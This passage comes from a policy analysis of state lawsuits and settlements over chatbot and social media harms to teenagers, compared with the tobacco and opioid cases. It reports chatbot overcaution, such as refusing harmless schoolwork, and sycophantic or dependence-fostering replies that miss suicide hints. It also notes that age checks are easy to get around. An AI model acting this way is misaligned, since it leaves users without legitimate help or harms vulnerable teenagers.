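Unlike the opioid deals, the Meta settlement releases only the states' claims, so individuals and school districts can keep suing. In May, Meta settled with the Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, whose case the court had chosen as a test for about 1,200 similar ones, according to Fortune (2026). The small rural district had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year program. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from such lawsuits and would fail. An AI developer facing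 fewer school district lawsuits could try to get a release that covers other districts before they sue.

### How the suits against OpenAI compare

Forty-two attorneys general signed the December 2025 letter that warned AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. Only eight states sued OpenAI together on 14 October 2026, compared with the 29 that sued Meta in 2023. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's is a Democrat.

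The eight states share lawyers, but each sued in its own courts. Counting Florida's case, Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims in parallel, and Texas has since added a tenth. The states that sued Meta together did so in federal court, partly because attorneys general can enforce the federal children's privacy law only there. A state that relies on its own statutes can sue in its own courts. Companies can often move a case to federal court when the two sides come from different states, but that rule doesn't apply when the plaintiff is a state.

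Separate suits protect the states from a single bad ruling. If a judge in Iowa dismisses the case there, Kansas can carry on, and OpenAI would have to win all ten cases to end the litigation. But no single judge can push both sides toward a settlement, as Judge Polster did in the opioid litigation. The judges could also order different changes to the same chatbot. OpenAI would have good reason to prefer one national agreement, and the state that reaches trial first will probably have the most influence over its terms.

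Levy reports that OpenAI wants AI policies that apply to the whole industry. A settlement could try to create them with a condition like Meta's, but the condition would be harder to meet. Meta has three obvious competitors, each running its own service, whereas people who want an AI companion can choose among dozens of companies or download an open-weight model, whose developer couldn't enforce a time limit. The states would have to name a few large hosted services and accept that some users would go elsewhere.

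### A hypothetical: 40 claims against one developer

A rough calculation shows why a developer might settle even if it expected to win most of its cases. All the figures are invented. Suppose that 40 states sue one chatbot developer, that each would receive $500 million if it won, and that each case costs the developer $15 million to defend whatever the result. The developer's expected cost is:

**40 × (chance that a state wins × $500 million + $15 million)**

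| Chance that each state wins | Expected awards | Defense costs | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 30% | $6.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 50% | $10.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $10.6 billion |

If each state has a 30% chance of winning, the developer expects to win 28 of the 40 cases, yet it should be willing to pay up to $6.6 billion to settle, or $165 million a state. Each state's claim is worth $150 million on average, minus what the state would spend on the trial. Settling for any amount between those two figures leaves both sides better off than a trial. The developer could also pay the $6.6 billion in ten equal yearly installments, which would cost it about $5.1 billion in today's money at 5% interest.

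The expected cost doesn't reflect the risk of a very large loss. If the 40 outcomes were unrelated, the developer would probably lose six to 18 cases and pay $3 billion to $9 billion in awards. But the states would use the same internal documents and similar legal arguments, so a developer that loses one case is more likely to lose the next. At the extreme, all 40 cases would have the same outcome, and the developer would have a 30% chance of owing $20 billion and a 70% chance of owing only its lawyers' fees. Expected awards are $6 billion either way, but a company that could not survive a $20 billion loss would pay more than $6 billion to avoid that risk.

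Now suppose each state has a 30% chance of winning, and one state's supreme court rules before the others. Its decision binds only that state's courts. The table shows the developer's new expected cost, depending on whether judges in the other 39 states give the decision any weight.

| Who wins the appeal | Other judges ignore the ruling | The ruling sways other judges |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $6.45 billion | $3.5 billion, if the states' chances fall to 15% |
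| The state | $6.95 billion | $9.9 billion, if the states' chances rise to 45% |

One appeal is worth very little by itself but several billion dollars if other courts follow it. How far they follow it depends on the legal reasoning behind the decision. If Florida's supreme court held that private conversations can't be a public nuisance, the eight October suits would continue, because those states rely mainly on consumer protection law. A ruling that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies would threaten nearly every case, and it would bind every state if it came from the US Supreme Court.

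### Who could afford to pay

These sums matter only if the developer can pay them, and Meta clearly can. The Journal gives its 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so the guaranteed payments average about 0.6% of that amount per year, or 0.85% if Meta pays the full $17.1 billion. According to Fortune, the states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than Meta agreed to pay.

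OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and lost money. Payments of $1.2 billion a year, the same as Meta's, would have used up about 9% of its revenue. OpenAI has been growing quickly and can raise money from investors, so it could probably afford them, especially over 10 or 18 years. But the states would be taking more of a risk than they did with Meta, because a promise to pay in 2035 is worth less from a company that has yet to earn a steady profit. Mallinckrodt's second bankruptcy, for example, reduced the payments it had promised. States could ask for larger payments in the early years.

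Character.AI has much less money to pay a settlement. In a liquidation, bankruptcy law puts penalties behind the claims of ordinary creditors, and a Chapter 11 plan has to give each creditor who objects at least what a liquidation would have paid. A state that won millions in penalties might therefore collect almost nothing. Attorneys general have sensibly concentrated on who buys the company, what happens to the chat histories and whether the restrictions on minors stay in place after the sale.

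A settlement could also tie a developer's payments to its sales, as the tobacco companies' annual payments are tied to the number of cigarettes they sell. A young AI company might find this easier to afford than a fixed sum, and states would collect more if the company grew. But the states would profit from the growth of a product they had accused of harming children. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general then asked the judge to reduce the bond.

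### What states did with the tobacco money

The 1998 tobacco settlement did not restrict how states could spend the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked the 46 states in the settlement how they had used it between 2000 and 2005. About 30% went to health care, 23% to covering state budget shortfalls, and only 3.5% to tobacco control.

Some governments sold bonds that they would repay from future tobacco payments. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found in 2014 that a group of them had raised about $3 billion through one kind of bond that would cost $64 billion to repay. The pattern of spending has not improved much since the early years. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which lobbies for more prevention, estimated that states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2024 budget year and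 spend less than 3% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

Tobacco prevention programs seem to work. Florida, which settled separately in 1997, spent some of its money on an advertising campaign, designed with teenagers, that attacked the tobacco companies' honesty. In two years, smoking fell from 18.5% to 11.1% among middle school students and from 27.4% to 22.6% among high school students. Cigarette prices also rose, so the campaign doesn't account for the whole decline. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared states that spent different amounts and estimated in 2008 that the country would have had between 2.2 million and 7.1 million fewer smokers by 2003 if every state had spent either the minimum or the optimal amount that federal health officials recommended.

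The 1998 tobacco settlement probably improved public health more by raising prices than by funding programs. Cigarette makers raised prices by about 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed, and higher prices reduce smoking however legislatures spend the settlement money. A settlement with a chatbot developer would have no such effect on people who use the free version, so its benefits would have to come from changes to the product and careful spending of the money.

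### What opioid money has bought

The lawyers who drafted the opioid agreements knew the tobacco history and wrote the 85% rule in response. The rule has worked better than no rule. KFF Health News, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof, tracked the more than $6 billion in opioid settlement money that state and local governments received in 2022 and 2023. Governments had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third for later. The researchers could not trace the rest. They found a little over $400 million for addiction treatment, roughly a fifth of the money spent or committed.

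The last third could not be traced because the agreements require little reporting. A state must publish what it spends on purposes other than opioid remediation, but it does not have to account for the 85% meant for remediation. By the spring of 2023, only 12 states had promised to publish details of all their spending. North Carolina is one of the better examples because it sends most of its money to local governments, which must report publicly on how they use it.

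State and local governments have also interpreted remediation broadly. Louisiana gives 20% of its opioid settlement money to sheriffs, and police departments elsewhere have bought squad cars and scanners. Some of this spending may help, since officers often reach an overdose first, but police budgets would probably have covered new cars anyway. The township of Irvington, New Jersey, spent about $632,000 on two concerts it described as opioid awareness events, according to the state's comptroller. In 2025 New Jersey's legislature directed $45 million of the state's share to hospital systems that expected to lose federal funding, over the objections of the attorney general, who had helped win the money.

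Nobody has shown how the opioid settlements affected the number of overdose deaths. US overdose deaths fell by about 27% in 2024, from roughly 110,000 to 80,000, the largest drop on record. Naloxone and treatment bought with settlement money very likely saved some lives. But opioid deaths also fell in Canada, where there was far less settlement money, and researchers have found signs that the illegal fentanyl supply weakened in both countries. The governments that spent the money mostly did not set up comparisons that could separate these causes.

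### Designing a fund for mental health

The Meta settlement could repeat some of these problems. Bansal and Hendrix list after-school and summer programs, digital wellness and youth mental health among the things states may fund. In California, which will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, the agreement earmarks the money for addressing youth harms linked to social media. But the California Attorney General's Office says the legislature and governor will decide how to spend a significant portion of it. Under the rules, a legislature with a deficit could use settlement money to pay for an existing after-school program and spend the savings elsewhere.

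States that negotiate with a chatbot developer could write a narrower list of permitted uses into the consent judgment and require each state to maintain its existing mental-health spending. The spending requirement is hard to enforce, because nobody knows what a legislature would otherwise have spent, but it would at least stop a state from openly replacing its own spending with settlement money. Requiring states to publish the recipient and purpose of every grant would cost little and make spending like Irvington's easier to find. The judgment could also forbid states to borrow against future payments.

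Choosing programs to fund is harder than it was in the opioid settlements. Methadone and buprenorphine cut the risk of death among people addicted to opioids by about half, so a county could spend its money on providing more of them. Nobody has tested a treatment for dependence on a chatbot. Awareness programs in schools are easy to fund but may achieve nothing. In MYRIAD, a British trial with more than 8,000 pupils, mindfulness lessons did no more for mental health than the schools' usual teaching.

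Care for people already in crisis has better evidence. In a study of 1,640 suicidal patients at American emergency departments, staff at some hospitals helped patients write a plan for the next crisis and telephoned them after they went home. Those patients had 45% fewer episodes of suicidal behavior over six months than patients who received usual care. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned to provide this help, so the true effect may be smaller. New Mexico's judge put most of his fund into treatment and screening, which looks like the right priority.

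How long the payments last also matters. Ten years of payments from Meta would last just long enough to train a child psychiatrist, but New Mexico's five-year fund would not. A state could use the early money for crisis care and the later money for salaries.

A state could also test whether the services it funds with settlement money work. If it can't open new clinics everywhere in the first year, it can choose by lottery which counties go first and compare them with the counties still waiting. A state that had proved a public nuisance with evidence of children sleeping in emergency room hallways would already know to measure how long a child in crisis waits for a bed.

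## Effects on how developers build and run chatbots

Lawsuits can compensate people for past harm through settlements, and they could also prevent harm if they give developers a reason to build safer chatbots. Since the first family sued in October 2024, developers have changed their products a great deal, mostly for users under 18. It is harder to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes and whether the changes work.

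### When liability deters

A company that thinks only of money will add a safeguard if it costs less than the liability it avoids. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 30% chance of losing $500 million in a lawsuit. A safeguard that halved that chance would save the developer $75 million on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that much. But if a judge would hold the developer liable with or without the safeguard, adding it would save no money, however many people it protected.

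Liability therefore deters a developer only if it expects to pay, knows which conduct would make it pay, and can change that conduct cheaply.

A lawsuit is less of a threat to a company close to bankruptcy, as Character Technologies was in 2026, than to OpenAI or Meta, which can expect to pay if they lose. Delay also weakens the threat. Education Week reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes that the New Mexico judge ordered, and the order's five-year term pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

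Public nuisance meets the second condition poorly because "unreasonable interference" is a standard that a judge applies after the harm. Florida's nuisance count, for example, doesn't specify which feature OpenAI should change. The October lawsuits create a different problem by making it risky for developers to advertise safeguards. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states call OpenAI's safety measures a façade and say that users can easily get around some of them. If an advertised safeguard fails, a state can use the advertisement as evidence of deception.

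Some changes are easy to make, such as rewriting a hosted chatbot's standing instructions, which a developer can do in an afternoon. But making a chatbot less flattering can drive customers away, since people in experiments have preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral one. Lawsuits will therefore probably do more to stop dangerous replies that hardly anyone wants than to reduce flattery and warmth.

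### What changed, and when

The table sets the main product changes beside the lawsuits and other pressures of the same weeks.

| Product change | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Character.AI limits sexual chat with minors | Megan Garcia sues the same day | Press coverage of her son's death |
| August 2025: Meta trains its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | New Mexico's suit, then 20 months old | A Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules; a letter from 44 attorneys general |
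| September 2025: OpenAI announces parental controls and age prediction | The Raine family sues in late August | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry; a Senate hearing |
| October 2025: Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for minors | Several suits by families | California passes its chatbot law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| January 2026: Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to AI characters | New Mexico's trial is days away | California's law takes effect |
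| August 2026: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June; the New Mexico judgment 12 days earlier | More state chatbot laws |

The timing of Character.AI's first restrictions is consistent with lawsuits changing how companies behave, but also with other explanations. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that the company announced them on the day Garcia sued. Safeguards take more than a day to design and release, so the company must have begun the work earlier. It may have expected the suit or the newspaper coverage, or it may have acted for other reasons.

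A year later the company went much further, saying it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, falling over time, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits". The company's statement, as quoted by Movieguide, mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. That omission isn't strong evidence either way, because a company defending wrongful death claims has good reason not to say that they made it change its product. The ban also cost the company fairly little, since it said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18.

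OpenAI made its changes in steps. According to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025), Sam Altman announced the age-prediction system on 16 September 2025. That was three weeks after the Raines sued and the same day that a Senate subcommittee heard from bereaved parents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then said he was "encouraged" by the company's response to the suit, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta had leverage that the families lacked, because he and Delaware's attorney general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional company.

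ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically moves users into this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents who link their accounts can now receive alerts about eating disorders as well as other serious risks. The announcement describes these changes as the next stage of earlier work and does not mention a lawsuit.

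Meta's record is the best evidence that press coverage can lead developers to change their chatbots. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta changed how it trained them about two weeks later, though New Mexico had already been suing it for 20 months. The timing of Meta's January 2026 decision looks more like preparation for trial than a response to the press. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court later found that Meta had made "significant improvements to adolescent protections" on its platforms during the case, but the judge did not say that the case had caused them.

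Lawsuits often create these other pressures. Reporters got the chat logs from the families' complaints. Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General. Garcia also campaigned for California's chatbot law. If the lawsuits started much of the pressure, counting only the changes that companies made in direct response understates the lawsuits' effect.

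Few of the changes in the table can be credited to public nuisance claims in particular, because most came before Florida filed the first such claim over AI companions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens eleven weeks after Florida sued, but it had already introduced the age-prediction system that the product depends on. The exception is Meta, which was already facing a nuisance claim when it restricted its chatbots.

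### Whether the changes work

The best test of this kind of change is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), though it didn't use a real product for teenagers. A language model played troubled teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote the 106 underlying scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran each chatbot with and without an added instruction, which they adapted from OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The instruction gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romance and emotional dependence, and encourage the teenager to seek help from people.

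| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

A paragraph of instructions prevented most failures over dependence and romance, but it did not help teenagers who only hinted that they were suicidal. Chatbots also still failed to respond properly in close to 75% of the cases where self-harm came up. A developer can fix problems that it can describe in an instruction, but recognizing hints probably takes better training. If Mathias Habib's father is right about his son's conversations, the chatbot failed to recognize hints in them.

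When the simulated teenager pushed back after a refusal, the chatbots' failures over diagnosing a mental-health condition also rose, by 11.8 percentage points without the instruction and 9.9 with it. Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and in a few cases they identified a risk there but put off a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

These percentages overstate how often a typical conversation goes wrong. Mock and colleagues made the scenarios difficult by design and counted a chatbot as failing a scenario if it failed any version of it. Another model did the grading. The researchers also tested the chatbots through developers' interfaces, so the results don't cover the extra protections in ChatGPT for Teens.

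OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed least often without the instruction, at 14.0%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 failed least often with it, at 7.5%. Google's Gemini models had the worst scores in both conditions. OpenAI and Meta have also faced the most pressure from state lawsuits, so these results are what one would expect if lawsuits reduced failures. But the companies differ in many other ways, and 18 chatbots are too few to separate the causes.

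*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of the controls, using a child's ChatGPT account linked to a parent's email address. Conversations about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes produced an alert, but those about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy never did. The current model gave fewer inappropriate answers than GPT-4o. The researchers published the study in January 2026, before OpenAI expanded the alerts. They did not test long conversations, in which OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken.

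The evidence on whether Character.AI's ban keeps minors out is poor. The company promised a new system for checking ages, and Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that doubts about it began the next day. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, describes the age limits as easy to avoid with a false age, but it relies on anecdotes for its claim that minors still get in. The 40 attorneys general in the company's bankruptcy call the restrictions incomplete.

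None of this research measures whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

### What liability did to the opioid trade

The opioid litigation provides a longer record, though its effects are hard to separate from other causes. Purdue stopped promoting its opioids to doctors in February 2018, when hundreds of governments were already suing. Johnson & Johnson agreed in its national settlement not to sell opioids in the United States. But opioid prescriptions had been falling since 2012, before most of the lawsuits, so the litigation can't explain most of the decline.

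The distributors' settlement requires the companies to limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can order, and to report orders above the limit. Distributors had used such limits for years under pressure from the Drug Enforcement Administration, but the settlement made them compulsory and generally bars the companies from telling pharmacies what the limits are. The limits also cover buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, so the settlement restricts the supply of a medicine needed for the treatment it pays for.

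Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia for *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*. Some tried to guess their ordering limits, and others said distributors cut them off without warning. A Texas pharmacist gave regular customers priority over people from out of town. A West Virginia pharmacy beside a treatment center reached its limit with two weeks of the ordering period left.

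The size of the effect is uncertain. Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 601 patients in five states for *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*. In the past year, 32% had gone without buprenorphine because they couldn't get a prescription filled, a quarter of them for at least a week. But of the 165 who reported a problem at the pharmacy, only 15 said the pharmacy couldn't order the drug because of a limit or shortage. Many more said the pharmacy had none in stock and had to order it. The limits could also have caused some of those cases, since pharmacists who fear an investigation may keep little in stock, but the survey can't show that.

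In 2020, patients with chronic pain sued CVS and Walgreens, alleging that the chains had refused to fill legitimate opioid prescriptions. The chains had not yet settled with the states, but they were already defendants in thousands of opioid suits and under federal scrutiny.

Opioid distributors responded to liability by restricting anything that resembled the conduct they had been sued over, because refusing an order rarely leads to a lawsuit and filling a suspicious one might. Chatbot developers have a similar incentive.

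### Possible side effects for chatbots

The closest parallel to a refused prescription is a chatbot that turns away someone in distress. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He admitted that this made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and promised to relax the limits. Ersoz and colleagues found that the child's account often refused harmless schoolwork, including questions about anatomy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, reports that some users supported protections for minors but said total bans took away emotional support.

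That is evidence of excessive caution, but nobody in these studies tracked what happened to a distressed person after a refusal. A judge can reduce the risk by deciding what counts as success. If an order treats every refusal as safe, a developer will make its chatbot refuse. The clinicians who worked with Mock and colleagues also marked a chatbot down for failing to ask about danger or suggest help, and a court could do the same.

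Lawsuits can also discourage companies from studying their own products, since plaintiffs can use the research as evidence. New Mexico relied on Meta's research, including a 2022 presentation reporting that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers because of possible liability. That is good evidence of the effect at a social media company. OpenAI has so far made more of its research public. Two months after the Raines sued, it published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and it now publishes tests of how its models treat users under 18. It may still avoid research whose results it would not want to publish.

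As one remedy, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to maintain its data programs for researchers and let universities, not Meta, decide who qualifies. An order against a chatbot developer could include the same requirement, though private conversations would need much stronger privacy protection than public posts.

A developer might also leave a state. Meta warned that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico. It has blocked news in Canada since 2023 to avoid a law that would make it pay publishers, and Pornhub has closed its site to visitors from many states that require age checks. A chatbot developer could do the same by blocking internet addresses in one state. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Education Week that locating users this way works reasonably well. So far Meta has chosen to appeal the New Mexico judgment instead of leaving.

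Users can also leave for other services. The law firm CMS says in *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), without giving figures, that after Character.AI barred minors, smaller developers with generally far less safe services advertised on social media to attract the displaced teenagers. The best figures come from research on pornography sites. David Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that after US states required age checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for its largest rival that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for software that hides a user's location rose by 24%. Searches don't measure visits, but these changes suggest that a large share of users look for a way around a rule.

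An open-weight model on a home computer would be the hardest alternative to regulate, but setting one up takes some skill, so a 14-year-old is probably more likely to use an overseas website.

Insurers may also stop covering chatbot developers. In late 2025 several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, and from January 2026 standard forms for general business insurance included optional exclusions for generative AI. Ordinary policies may not cover governments' lawsuits anyway. In 2022 the supreme courts of Delaware and Ohio held that insurers didn't have to defend drug companies against local governments' opioid suits, because the governments were suing over their own costs rather than anyone's injury. Losing insurance gives a rich developer more reason to be careful, but a poor one may fail and leave its victims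 unpaid.

### Who should make the rules

Critics of these lawsuits object that judges and private lawyers should not write the rules for an industry. In 2000, Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, called the government's suits against tobacco and gun companies "faux legislation." A legislature can hear from everyone a rule would affect, whereas a court hears only the parties. Private lawyers who earn a share of the money recovered don't answer to voters. And a company that can't risk a trial may accept rules in a settlement that no legislature would have passed.

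Judge Biedscheid agreed with part of this, noting that the social media limits in Britain, the European Union and Australia had all come from parliaments rather than individual court cases. He also couldn't give orders to the phone companies and app stores that might know a child's age. Neama Rahmani, a former federal prosecutor, told Education Week that rules for social media need to be uniform and come from Congress.

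The objection is weaker when a state is enforcing a statute that its legislature wrote, as New Mexico was. In most states, voters also elect the attorney general who decides to sue. Courts can also obtain documents that legislatures rarely see. New Mexico's trial made public a 2019 analysis in which Meta found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts it had recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. A legislature can't write a sensible rule about recommendations without access to such information. But many cases end before a trial, as Garcia's did, and the evidence can then stay private.

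Supporters also argue that lawsuits push legislatures to act. Tobacco litigation made millions of company documents public in the 1990s, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. But after cities began suing gunmakers in 1998, Congress barred most such suits in 2005. Chatbot lawsuits could lead to either outcome, since the same Congress has considered both a duty of care for AI developers and proposals to block state AI laws.

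### Comparing the legal routes

| Route | What a developer can learn in advance | Effect on chatbots so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Very little until a court rules | One order on Meta's chatbots, under appeal | Vague standard, uncertain law |
| State consumer protection suits | Don't mislead users about safety | None by court order; voluntary changes while cases were pending | A company can change its promises instead of its product |
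| Suits by families and users | Which past replies led to claims | Changes at Character.AI and OpenAI soon after filing | Arbitration, private settlements |
| Statutes | The specific duties | Disclosures, suicide protocols, breaks for minors | Narrow lists that can date quickly |

Consumer protection suits can change a product's design as well as its advertising, as Meta's national settlement shows. But a settlement requires the company's agreement. If a case goes to judgment, a developer that has stopped calling its chatbot safe for teenagers can argue that it no longer deceives anyone. That argument doesn't defeat a nuisance claim, because warning people about a danger to the public doesn't end it.

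Private suits are closest in time to product changes and provide the most vivid evidence. But a settlement doesn't establish which design choice was wrong, so developers have to guess.

Statutes give developers the clearest instructions, and they bind competitors too, so users are less likely to move to a less careful company. But statutes can be too narrow. The British government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role play, and critics cited by CMS say this could miss general companion apps that encourage emotional dependence. Legislatures tend to prohibit what has already caused a scandal, and a developer can comply while designing something equally harmful that the statute doesn't mention.

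Nuisance law is useful mainly because it can reach a harmful combination of features that no statute lists, and it doesn't require a false statement. But it will deter developers only if judges say which features made the conduct unreasonable. If a court found that OpenAI kept offering a model after its own tests showed that it encouraged suicidal users, other developers would know to withdraw a model when their tests showed the same thing. A judgment that condemned ChatGPT in general would give them almost nothing to act on.
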